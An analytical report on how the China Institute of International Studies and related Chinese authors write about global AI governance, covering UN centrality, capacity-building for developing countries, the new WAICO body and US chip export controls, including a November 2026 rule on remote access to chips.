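# What the China Institute of International Studies publishes on artificial intelligence and its global governance

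## The institute, its publications and whose views they carry

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS, 中国国际问题研究院) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its staff of about 100 is a mix of senior diplomats, scholars and young graduates in international relations. It publishes a journal in Chinese and English and an annual survey of world affairs, and its researchers also write for the press. Artificial intelligence is a fairly recent subject in these publications, which mostly treat it as a matter of diplomacy. They cover where countries should make international rules for AI, how poorer countries can get the computing power and skills to use it, what US limits on chip exports mean for China, and what Beijing and Washington could usefully discuss.

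### A ministry's think tank

The institute dates from November 1956, when the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a proposal by the diplomat Zhang Wentian for an Institute of International Relations within the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was the first Chinese institution to work solely on international affairs. It left the Academy in 1958. During the quarrel with the Soviet Union, its staff helped draft the "Nine Commentaries", the Chinese Communist Party's polemics against Moscow, so it has written on the state's behalf since its early years. The institute dissolved during the Cultural Revolution. In 1973, after President Nixon's visit to Beijing, Premier Zhou Enlai ordered its revival to serve Chinese diplomacy, and in 1979 the Foreign Ministry defined its mission as medium- and long-term, strategic and policy-oriented research. It took its current English name in 1986.

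An outside profile, Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies*, gives the purpose of this research as "to facilitate central government decision-making". In July 2020 CIIS opened a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy, the official name for the president's foreign policy ideas, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke at the ceremony. The centre gave CIIS a role beyond advising government, since its stated purpose includes interpreting and promoting those ideas as well as researching them.

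Chen Bo is the current president and spoke in that role in July 2026 (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2026). BRSN (2019) listed eight research departments, none of them for technology. Five covered regions or countries (the United States, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean), and the others covered developing countries, the world economy, and international strategy. Unless CIIS has reorganised since, its staff who write about AI are specialists in America, development or strategy who have taken up the subject.

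### Two institutes with similar names

Like CIIS, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院) is in Beijing, but it is about four times as large and its parent is the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. CSIS, a Washington think tank, states the connection outright in *Original Source*, its guide to Chinese publications, in the entry on CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*. A 2011 profile by the US government's Open Source Center (OSC) cites a 2006 ranking of Chinese think tanks by influence that placed CIIS in the top five and CICIR sixth.

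The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) grew out of Shanghai's city government rather than a ministry. SIIS says its first president was a vice mayor of Shanghai, and it also claims a role in shaping foreign policy. It has its own English journal, *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies*. In *About the Journal*, SIIS promises double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

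Researchers at the other two institutes also write about AI. Li Yan of CICIR has argued that AI governance is about balancing security and development, and Lu Chuanying of SIIS has written on the "Chinese wisdom" in the government's AI principles. The institutes also share speakers and authors. When CIIS released a report on global security in April 2026, China Daily printed the views of three speakers in *Navigating a new global security situation* (Yang, Charles and Piao, 2026). One of them, Yang Mingjie, is CICIR's president.

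### The journal

The Chinese edition, 国际问题研究 (*Guoji Wenti Yanjiu*), dates back to 1959 and is the oldest international studies publication in China, according to CSIS's *Original Source*. The English edition, *China International Studies*, started in December 2005. Both appear every two months. They do not always carry the same articles, so a citation needs to specify the edition. The entry *中国国际问题研究* in NCPSSD, a national database of social science journals, lists the Foreign Ministry as the English edition's supervising authority and CIIS as the body that runs it.

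CIIS staff do the editing. The Chinese edition prints the name of a responsible editor at the end of an article. Bruegel's *Ruan Zongze*, an undated speaker's biography, lists Ruan, a CIIS vice president, as editor-in-chief of the English edition. He may no longer hold the post. He has moved between the institute and diplomatic posts during his career. He joined CIIS in 1988, served at the embassy in London, became a vice president of the institute, was minister counsellor at the Washington embassy from 2007 to 2011, and then returned to CIIS. In a self-description reproduced in the directory 万维's *《中国国际问题研究(英文版)》期刊信息* (2024), the journal lists academics, research institutes and "government policy-makers" among its readers and promises authors "at home and abroad".

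The first 2024 issue of *国际问题研究*, dated 15 January, gives a fair idea of who writes for the journal. It opens with a speech that Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a member of the Party's Politburo, gave on 9 January at a symposium CIIS co-hosted. A section on Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy follows, in which Ma Xinmin, a vice president of the Chinese Society of International Law, sets out China's view of the international order. The rest is closer to ordinary scholarship on foreign countries. Zhang Jie of Xi'an International Studies University, for example, examines how India courts developing countries.

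The third English issue of 2026 has a similar mix. Yang Jiemian, whom SIIS's *Institute for Foreign Policy Studies* lists among its experts, wrote the lead article, and Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote on US-China competition under Trump. No title in either issue mentions AI. The journal covers AI only occasionally, and another Fudan professor wrote one of its main articles on AI governance, *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025).

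### The annual reports

CIIS compiles the *Blue Book on International Situation and China's Foreign Affairs*, and World Affairs Press publishes it. The Chinese version began in 2006 and the English one in 2009. Chen Bo has said that CIIS means it both for Chinese readers who want to understand the world and for foreigners who want to understand Chinese diplomacy. Diplomats attend the launches. According to *Book hailed for fostering understanding* (Ji, 2025), the 2024/25 edition had one part on world trends and China's relations with other countries and another on the achievements of Chinese diplomacy.

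Press reports of the book launches cover the themes that CIIS chose to promote but do not list the chapters, so they do not show how much of the books is about AI. The latest edition has at least 29 chapters and may include material on AI that the reports do not mention.

The 2022/23 edition of the blue book came out in March 2023. Tsinghua University's summary, *Blue Book on international situation, China's diplomacy released*, lists its themes as American hegemony, the war in Ukraine and solidarity among developing countries, and does not mention AI. Sun (2023), in *Book on international situation, China's diplomacy outlines challenges in 2023*, reports that around the launch Shen Yamei, who directed US studies at CIIS, named technology as one of two areas in which Washington was competing with China. She cited limits on high-tech exports, sanctions and the accusations against TikTok.

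The 2024/25 edition followed in August 2025. By then the Chinese government had published its principles for AI governance and, weeks earlier, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In a report on the edition's launch, Ji cites Chen Bo's remarks on stability, multipolarity and inclusive globalisation but does not mention AI.

CIIS launched the 2025/26 edition on 29 July 2026, twelve days after Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI in Shanghai. Yet China Daily's *China boosting global stability amid volatility* (2026) contains only one explicit reference to AI, from a guest, Türkiye's ambassador, who mentioned the opportunities it offers while describing an age of multiple crises. A scholar from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences spoke more vaguely of new technological breakthroughs. Chen's summary of the April 2026 security report covers regional hot spots and China's stabilising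 role, but not AI.

Over three years, the launch publicity went from mentioning export limits, to not mentioning AI, to including a passing remark about it by an ambassador. This is decent evidence of the institute's priorities, though weak evidence of what the books contain. CIIS's leaders have not been presenting AI as one of the institute's main themes, even while the government they answer to was making it one of its own.

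### Signed commentary

CIIS researchers also write opinion pieces and give interviews under their own names, which the newspaper or broadcaster edits. China Daily and the television network CGTN, where Shen made her remarks, are state media that publish in English for audiences abroad. The pieces are short and respond to the week's events, so they can show how a CIIS researcher explains a new dispute before a journal article could. Yuan Sha's commentary on relations with the United States is one example.

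### Official policy, staff writing and outside articles

The texts are better sorted by author than by where they appear, because the place of publication is a poor guide to a text's authority. Wang Yi's speech, for example, appeared in an academic journal with an English abstract, but it is still a statement by the foreign minister.

Official policy consists of government documents and leaders' speeches, wherever they are published. These show what China has publicly committed to, but not whether it will keep those commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps a collection, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, on its Department of Arms Control pages.

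Writing by CIIS staff shows how the ministry's own researchers justify that policy and which arguments they think will persuade others. It does not commit the ministry to anything, and it may also show ideas under discussion that the government has not adopted.

Articles by outside authors express their own views, but they give some sense of the range of acceptable argument in China because the editors of a ministry-supervised journal chose to publish them. Some outside authors work at institutions with ties to the ministry. The website of Wu's and Cai's institute at Fudan carries the heading "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027 (IIS Fudan, 2026).

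### The Global AI Governance Initiative

To tell what a CIIS author adds, one needs to know what the government had already said. The main reference is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed and the government issued in October 2023. In it, the government asks countries and AI developers to:

- Put people first, and use AI to raise human well-being and to help with sustainable development and problems such as climate change.
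- Respect national sovereignty. Companies that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs.
- Develop AI for good and within international law, keep it from terrorists and criminals, and act with prudence in military uses, major powers above all.
- Accept that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. Share knowledge and open-source technology. Do not form exclusive groups to hold others back or disrupt the AI supply chain through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.
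- Test AI systems and manage them according to their level of risk. Make them more explainable and predictable, and keep them under human control.
- Write laws that protect privacy and data security.
- Prevent bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in data, algorithms and products.
- Set ethical rules, with review and accountability.
- Reach international decisions gradually, by wide participation and consensus, with respect for differences in national policy.
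- Build technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against the risks of AI.
- Give developing countries a greater voice and help them close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Support discussion within the United Nations framework of an international institution for AI.

The text names no country, although its passage on supply chains plainly fits US chip controls, and it does not specify what the international institution would do or who would pay for it. A CIIS author who calls for equal rights and condemns "exclusive groups" is restating the text, but one who estimates what the chip controls cost or describes how a UN body would work is adding to it.

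The official position has also changed since. In his January 2024 speech, Wang Yi mentioned the Initiative in only one sentence, in a paragraph on the Global Security Initiative, China's set of proposals on international security. The ministry also filed its AI papers under arms control, which, together with the speech, suggests that diplomats at first handled AI largely as a security matter. Later documents, including a September 2024 action plan on AI capacity-building, covered development more fully. When Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, the first of his four points was about growth. He called AI a new engine of the world economy and encouraged open-source work, according to the text in People's Daily (2026). He also asked for "a symphony of international cooperation", as quoted in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). The Initiative remains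 in force. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said that month that China was actively implementing it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### Reading CIIS for signals

Foreign analysts have long read institutes like this one for hints about policy. Shambaugh wrote in a 2002 survey, *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, that the institutes' publications, and conversations with their staff, often give important indications of wider policy debates. CIIS seems worth reading this way because the ministry runs it, former ambassadors have headed it, and people like Ruan move between embassy and institute, so its staff probably know what ministry officials are thinking.

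But Shambaugh's survey also found that the publications reflect competition among the institutes and their staff, so a bold article may be a bid for attention rather than a leak. The survey predates Xi's leadership by ten years, and an institute that now has a formal duty to promote the president's ideas may print less of the debate than it once did. Much of the output is also meant for foreigners. At the 2025 launch, Cameroon's ambassador praised the Blue Book for helping China's story "to be told and understood across the world". That describes public diplomacy, and it gives no reason to expect internal disagreement in the book.

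Dates help to distinguish restatements of official policy from new ideas. In September 2021 Xi told the UN General Assembly that the world has only one international system, with the United Nations at its core. Ma Xinmin quoted that line at the start of his 2024 article and built his account of the international order around it. A CIIS author who now writes that the UN should lead on AI is applying the 2021 position to a new technology, and that statement alone is not evidence that policy has changed. A proposal to give particular powers to a particular UN body would be some evidence, if it appeared before the government had proposed the same thing.

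## The United Nations and the AI divide

Chinese officials and scholars have a fairly standard argument for UN centrality, the position that the United Nations should be the main place for making international AI rules. It goes like this:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI capability.
2. The existing rules are a patchwork, and developing countries had little part in writing them.
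3. Only the UN gives every state a seat.
4. So countries should make the rules at the UN, and the rules should come with capacity-building, which means help for developing countries to get the infrastructure, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

The main article on these ideas in CIIS's journal, published in 2025, is by an outside author, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Much of the supporting commentary also comes from Fudan.

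The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because someone could accept all of them and still want the countries that build advanced AI to write the rules among themselves, on the grounds that only those countries can carry them out. Chen Zhimin (2026), a Fudan researcher writing in People's Daily, supplies part of the missing argument. He calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative intergovernmental organisation, and argues that working through it protects developing countries' equal part in setting the agenda and helps the rules apply everywhere. His point about equal participation is sound, but his claim about the rules applying everywhere is more doubtful, because it depends on whether the United States and its companies would accept them.

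### Unequal access and unequal say

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and influence over AI rules. The first three concern access to the technology, and a country can lack access without lacking influence, or the reverse. A small state with no large data centre may still vote at the UN, while a country with many data centres may have no say in a document that the G7 writes. *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance* (Cai, 2025) lists the two problems separately, as a North-South gap in technological capabilities and an "imbalance of discourse power". "Discourse power" is a common Chinese term for the ability to set the terms of a debate.

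*从人工智能"时代之问"到29国签署协定，全球AI治理要防的不只是机器失控* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, splits the divide more finely into access (affording networks and computing), capability (adapting and running models locally), rules, and benefits. The last covers countries that supply resources to the AI industry but stay at the bottom of its value chain. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan gave an example in Yang (2026), *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*. Developing countries hold valuable local data but lack the computing power to process it, so both the data and the profits go abroad.

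The evidence for unequal access is strong. Huxiu cites World Bank figures showing that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to customers, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. That leaves about 23% for middle-income countries, which include China. The figures exclude the data centres that the biggest AI firms build for themselves, so they probably understate the concentration.

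Chinese commentators often cite the number of countries excluded from AI governance as evidence that countries have an unequal say in it. Mao Li (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, writes that as of 2025, 118 countries were almost completely shut out of discussions on AI governance. The number appears to come from a UN advisory body, which in 2024 looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Mao's wording is too strong, because UN members among the 118 could take part in the General Assembly's work on AI. But the original count does support the claim of unequal say, and being left out of these initiatives gives those countries a good reason to prefer the UN.

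The two inequalities need different remedies, because a training course does not give a country a vote on a technical standard and a seat at a meeting in Geneva does not give it computing power. In the Chinese argument, each remedy is worth little without the other. Huxiu writes that countries without an AI industry have only a formal right to speak about the rules, because they cannot influence them in practice. That seems mostly right, although small states have sometimes influenced UN negotiations on other subjects by voting together.

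Developing countries also differ in what they are likely to need. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort them by capability into types, one of which includes the Pacific and Caribbean island states. Brazil or Indonesia may want computing power and a share in writing standards, while a small island state may get more from a shared weather-warning system. A single capacity-building programme is therefore unlikely to suit both.

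### Cai's diagnosis and remedy

Cai's article in *China International Studies* starts from four problems: fragmented rules, concentrated technology and resources, large differences in states' ability to regulate, and disagreement over the values behind regulation. She describes a system with many layers and several centres of power, in which technology companies and standards-setting bodies have become "quasi-governance actors" that shape the rules in practice without being governments. Developing countries are at a structural disadvantage in setting agendas, making rules and obtaining technology, which keeps the AI divide in place.

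Chen finds the United States, the European Union and China moving apart in their principles, regulatory instruments and strategic aims. Jiang (2025), in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, gives a more concrete account of the split between the United States and the EU. The United States is deregulating while the EU has binding law, which makes their standards hard to align. According to Chen, China's domestic approach relies on separate rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Developers there face requirements for risk assessments, algorithm registration and labels on AI-generated content.

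Cai proposes China's approach as the remedy and says it has four elements: a balance between development and security, technological autonomy combined with openness, more cooperation among developing countries, and capacity-building. Most of this restates the Global AI Governance Initiative, but Cai goes further by treating companies and standards bodies as rule-makers. Under the Initiative, AI developers should behave well, but they do not make the rules. Cai also adds technological autonomy, which the Initiative does not mention. Autonomy fits China's domestic drive for self-reliance better than it fits a programme of global cooperation, and Cai seems to pair it with openness to reconcile the two.

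One difficulty with the argument is that China appears in it twice, first as one of three powers whose approaches are diverging and then as the source of the solution. A third approach reduces fragmentation only if the others adopt it, and neither the United States nor the European Union has shown any sign of doing so. The first premise has a similar problem. Jiang blames "a handful of developed countries and leading corporations" for monopolising AI, but Mao writes proudly that China is in the world's first tier, with the most AI patent applications and the most model downloads. Chinese authors tend to place China with the developing countries when they discuss the unfairness of the rules, but among the leaders when they discuss technology. Both descriptions are partly true, but a poorer country might reasonably see China as part of the concentration.

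Cai's abstract ends by presenting China's approach as "an alternative institutional pathway" and does not mention the UN. This is quite different from recommending that the rules be made at the UN. Cai is also connected to the policy she recommends. She is deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened on 26 July 2025 during the opening ceremony of the government's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to PECC, a Pacific economic cooperation body. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body, on the same day, and Cai's article came out three weeks later.

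A later paper from the same centre, *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, 2026), describes the UN as the body with the greatest potential to connect the various efforts, by providing a platform, shaping norms and building capacity. This claim is more careful than the official one because it leaves open whether the UN will succeed.

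### The UN's record on AI

The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States and China both backed the first. China introduced the second, on capacity-building, and it passed by consensus in July with 143 co-sponsors, as Lingua Sinica notes. The second resolution is probably the best evidence for the UN route, because most countries co-sponsored it and none blocked it. But supporting it committed countries to little, since General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and this one did not oblige any country to provide money or computing power.

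In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent mechanisms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Chen says China supported both and takes part in them. Neither can make binding rules, so the UN still lacks the function assigned to it in the argument.

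A common objection is that UN consensus is too slow for AI. Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, in the UN's Global Digital Compact. They took eleven months to settle the terms and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026, 22 months after the agreement. The leading AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

One reply is that the UN has sped up. Zhang Guihong (2025), in *Proactive smart watch*, cites a UN report for 2024 that counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies, a 79% increase. But more projects don't show that the UN is making rules faster, and spreading hundreds of them over 53 bodies could be a sign of the same fragmentation that Chinese authors complain about elsewhere.

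A better reply is that the UN does not need to do the urgent work. It could collect evidence, agree on principles and organise help for poorer countries while national regulators deal with new models. China already behaves more or less this way. In September 2026 a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about calls from US technology leaders to slow AI development. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that no single country or company could find an effective solution alone and that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance. In the same answer, Guo cited version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives the UN a smaller role than "main channel" suggests, because the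 rules that matter most in the short run would still be national.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US government had already complained in *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

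The objection is exaggerated as a description of the panel and the dialogue, because nothing the UN has created comes close to centralised control. It is still a serious problem for the Chinese argument, because a body in which every state has a seat cannot produce rules for every state if the country with many of the leading AI companies announces in advance that it will not accept them. Chinese authors seldom explain how they would overcome this.

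### Capacity-building and Chinese influence

China followed the July 2024 resolution with an action plan that September. Lingua Sinica lists its five areas as infrastructure, cooperation on models and applications, skills, data, and safety. The first workshop under the plan, in Shanghai, drew representatives of nearly 40 countries, according to Jiang. In July 2026 Xi Jinping added more specific promises, which China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) sets out:

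- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years
- AI application centres with six regional and other groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN
- help for 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that gives warnings of dangerous weather

The training promise comes to 1,000 places a year. If China shared them equally among Mao's 118 countries, each would get eight or nine. That could make a real difference to a small ministry where nobody understands AI, but it does very little to close the gap in data centres. So far the programme is better suited to helping countries use and regulate AI than build it.

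The head of a Singapore academy for the digital economy also made a safety argument for this kind of help. He said in a Xinhua interview that month that global AI safety would have a firmer basis only when more countries could develop and govern AI themselves. He also warned that governance that deals only with risk, and does nothing to build developing countries' abilities, could create new inequality.

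Critics reply that capacity-building extends Chinese influence and markets. In *South-South cooperation*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Tao (2025) places China's work with developing countries within a wider contest with the United States for influence and markets. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, argues that China will export norms, values and biases along with its hardware and software.

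Chinese authors' own examples partly support this. The cooperation Jiang lists includes a Chinese company's monitoring system in Djibouti's free trade zone and a Malaysian AI infrastructure plan that uses Huawei chips and the DeepSeek model. These projects help the buyers, but they also bring sales to Chinese companies. Malaysia's government played down its part in the Huawei plan soon after the announcement, which suggests that buyers know such deals have political drawbacks.

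But help with a commercial motive can still be useful, and the same objection applies to the United States, which has a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. For a developing country, it is more useful to consider how easily it could change supplier later. It can download an open model such as DeepSeek's, adapt it and run it on its own machines without the developer's permission. A national system built on one company's chips and software is much harder to replace. By that test, open models and training for regulators carry less risk of dependence than infrastructure deals.

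### WAICO and the UN

The Chinese argument has produced an institution, WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which noted in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Xinhua reported that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The Foreign Ministry was then still talking about getting the organisation up and running, so there is no programme of work to judge yet.

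Chinese commentators say WAICO supplements the UN rather than competing with it. Chen calls it a "useful supplement" to existing UN mechanisms and says it is open to all countries. Lu Chuanying, now a professor at Tongji University, describes it mainly as a response to developing countries' demands for capacity-building. Huxiu distinguishes the two roles most clearly, saying that the UN's mechanisms provide a place to discuss principles but cannot organise resources for long-term projects, while WAICO would turn the principles into training, affordable computing power and risk-management systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which at least shows that he did not want to treat WAICO as a rival.

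Officials have been less clear. On 17 July a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry how WAICO related to the UN's AI platforms. According to Xinhua's report of the briefing, the spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that China had always favoured AI governance within the UN framework and that it would follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Lin did not say which organisation would do what, but he did say that China wanted to work with others on aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which goes well beyond running projects.

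Competition is most likely over standards. A summary by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already works on AI standards. WAICO would strengthen the UN by feeding its members' views into that work, but issuing its own standards would add to the fragmentation that Chinese authors say they want to end. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, discusses WAICO becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI. CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, collected views from experts who see both risks and benefits. They say the spread of cheap Chinese models might also spread Chinese governance principles and deepen a geopolitical divide. But WAICO could make AI safer if it led to more rigorous testing, they say, because some leading Chinese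 models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

Some of the best support for the critics comes from a Chinese state newspaper. A China Daily opinion article, reprinted by CCPIT as *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (2025), welcomed the proposal as a "counterweight" to the American framework. It predicted that a global body would set technical standards and certification rules for US companies to follow, and that the United States could be put on the defensive if participation became a condition of market access. This is close to what Washington says it fears. The article does not speak for the government, and it also asks whether the proposal will remain "primarily symbolic", but it shows that people outside the West also see WAICO as a competitor.

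WAICO's membership also fits poorly with the argument for the UN, which is that every state has a seat there. WAICO has 38 members, about a fifth of the UN's 193 and far fewer than the 143 countries that co-sponsored China's resolution in 2024. In Shanghai, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is open to all, but most nations have not joined so far, and any rules it made would have less claim to represent the world than a General Assembly resolution.

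China's policy has changed here too. In 2023 the Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussion of an international AI institution within the UN framework. Three years later China founded an independent one, headquartered in Shanghai. Cai's phrase about an alternative institutional pathway describes that outcome better than UN centrality does. China may have concluded that the UN could not deliver practical help quickly enough, or it may have wanted an organisation it could lead, or both. China's claim that WAICO supplements the UN will be fairly convincing if the organisation keeps to training, computing power and shared applications, but much less so if its first major product is a set of technical standards.

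## US technology controls and talks between China and the United States

American companies design most of the advanced chips that train AI models, so the US government can influence how much computing power other countries get, including those that the UN or WAICO might want to help. It has limited sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The CIIS researchers who have criticised the limits work in the institute's Department of American Studies, and they treat the limits more as a problem in China's relations with the United States than as a question about AI.

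Wang Yufan (2023) argued in *Commentaries by Wang Yufan* that Washington had softened its language to placate American business but still aimed to contain China. The Biden administration described its approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies. Yuan Sha (2024) wrote in *China-U.S. AI Dialogue More Relevant than Ever* that the United States was using this approach for the "repression" of China in AI, through export controls on advanced semiconductors, a longer list of restricted companies and limits on investment. She discussed this in one paragraph and gave no figures.

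In 2023, CIIS's journal, *国际问题研究*, published a fuller analysis by an outside author, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University. Zhao describes a US strategy of subsidising chipmaking at home and building a "chip alliance" abroad to keep technology from China. He also names three obstacles to the strategy: rivalries within the US chip industry, conflict between the government and chip companies, and disagreement with allies. These points are more useful than Wang's and Yuan's remarks about American motives because they can be checked against later events.

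### Four claims against the controls

Wang and Yuan share a premise with official critics, who have made the case at greater length. It comes down to four claims:

- The controls stretch the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce.
- They split supply chains.
- They harm third countries.
- They fail to hold China back, and push it towards self-reliance.

The Foreign Ministry makes the first three. People's Daily (2025) makes the last one in an article attacking US pressure on other countries to stop using Huawei's AI chips. It adds that this pressure violates other nations' right to choose their own path in AI.

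The claim about national security is legal and moral. Evidence can show what the controls cover, but not where to draw the line between security and commerce. World Trade Organization law doesn't easily settle that either, because it lets members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the United States holds that each country judges those interests for itself. The claims about supply chains and self-reliance are predictions. The claim about third countries raises both the legal question of whether Washington may regulate a Malaysian company's customers and the factual question of whether the company loses money.

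### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. But a Chinese company can use chips without owning them, for example by renting time on chips in another company's data centre in Malaysia and training a model over the internet.

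Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
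- A data centre that already exceeds the threshold has 90 days to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying companies that have their headquarters in the United States.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced, is gone.

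BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that remote access should face protections similar to those on physical shipments. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. This may mean that the White House wanted the rule more than the export-control specialists did.

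The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the usual Chinese term for applying American law to conduct outside America. Guo said the United States had stretched the concept of national security too far, interfered in trade between China and other countries, disrupted supply chains and gone against understandings between the two governments. He promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests but did not name any.

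### How the claims hold up

BIS's reasoning is sound if the original restriction is justified, since any good reason to stop a company from buying a chip is also a good reason to stop it from renting the same chip. The Chinese objection therefore has to be about the original restriction, and it has some merit. Morrison Foerster says the controls since 2022 are meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models for both military and civilian uses. The threshold is also low. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so a limit of about 760 will cover a good deal of ordinary business computing.

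US policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The conditions cap shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and require buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). At about the same time, Congress was considering limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the United States was sending mixed signals about its aims. In defence of the two policies, both use licences, which let officials judge each case, but it is still difficult to argue that a chip is too dangerous to rent out in Singapore while approving its sale in China.

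Washington critics of the controls accept part of the security argument for them. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the Biden administration's chip policy largely a failure and says that losing the whole Chinese market will hurt American companies and security. But it also says the government is right to keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military. It disputes how broad the controls should be, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's language leaves little room for any controls.

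The prediction about supply chains has been largely accurate. Under the November rule, a factory that makes advanced chips must treat many of them as restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. How it can show this now depends on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based, so the rule sorts customers by nationality. The controls also impose costs on Americans. Paul Triolo, a consultant writing for the Asia Society, argues that they are seriously damaging US makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and cites an April 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs in the United States.

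But China has also helped to split supply chains, and each government has used the other's dependence on them to bargain. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, which would have covered some goods made abroad. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) reports that under a truce the following month, China suspended the worldwide application of those controls, and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

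The exclusion for US companies is the strongest evidence for the Chinese side's argument about third countries. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. The US says the five countries carry a high risk of chips being diverted to China, which may be true, but the rule still burdens buyers who have done nothing wrong. The size of that burden will depend on how quickly BIS grants licences, and the rule has been in force for less than three weeks. Most other countries benefit from the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which removes the threat of worldwide licensing.

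That episode also supports Zhao. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from partners and allies, two of the three constraints Zhao named in 2023. The H200 decision supports him too, and it is evidence against Wang's view that only the language was changing. Zhao was right about the friction, but it has slowed the controls without reversing them, and neither constraint prevented the November rule.

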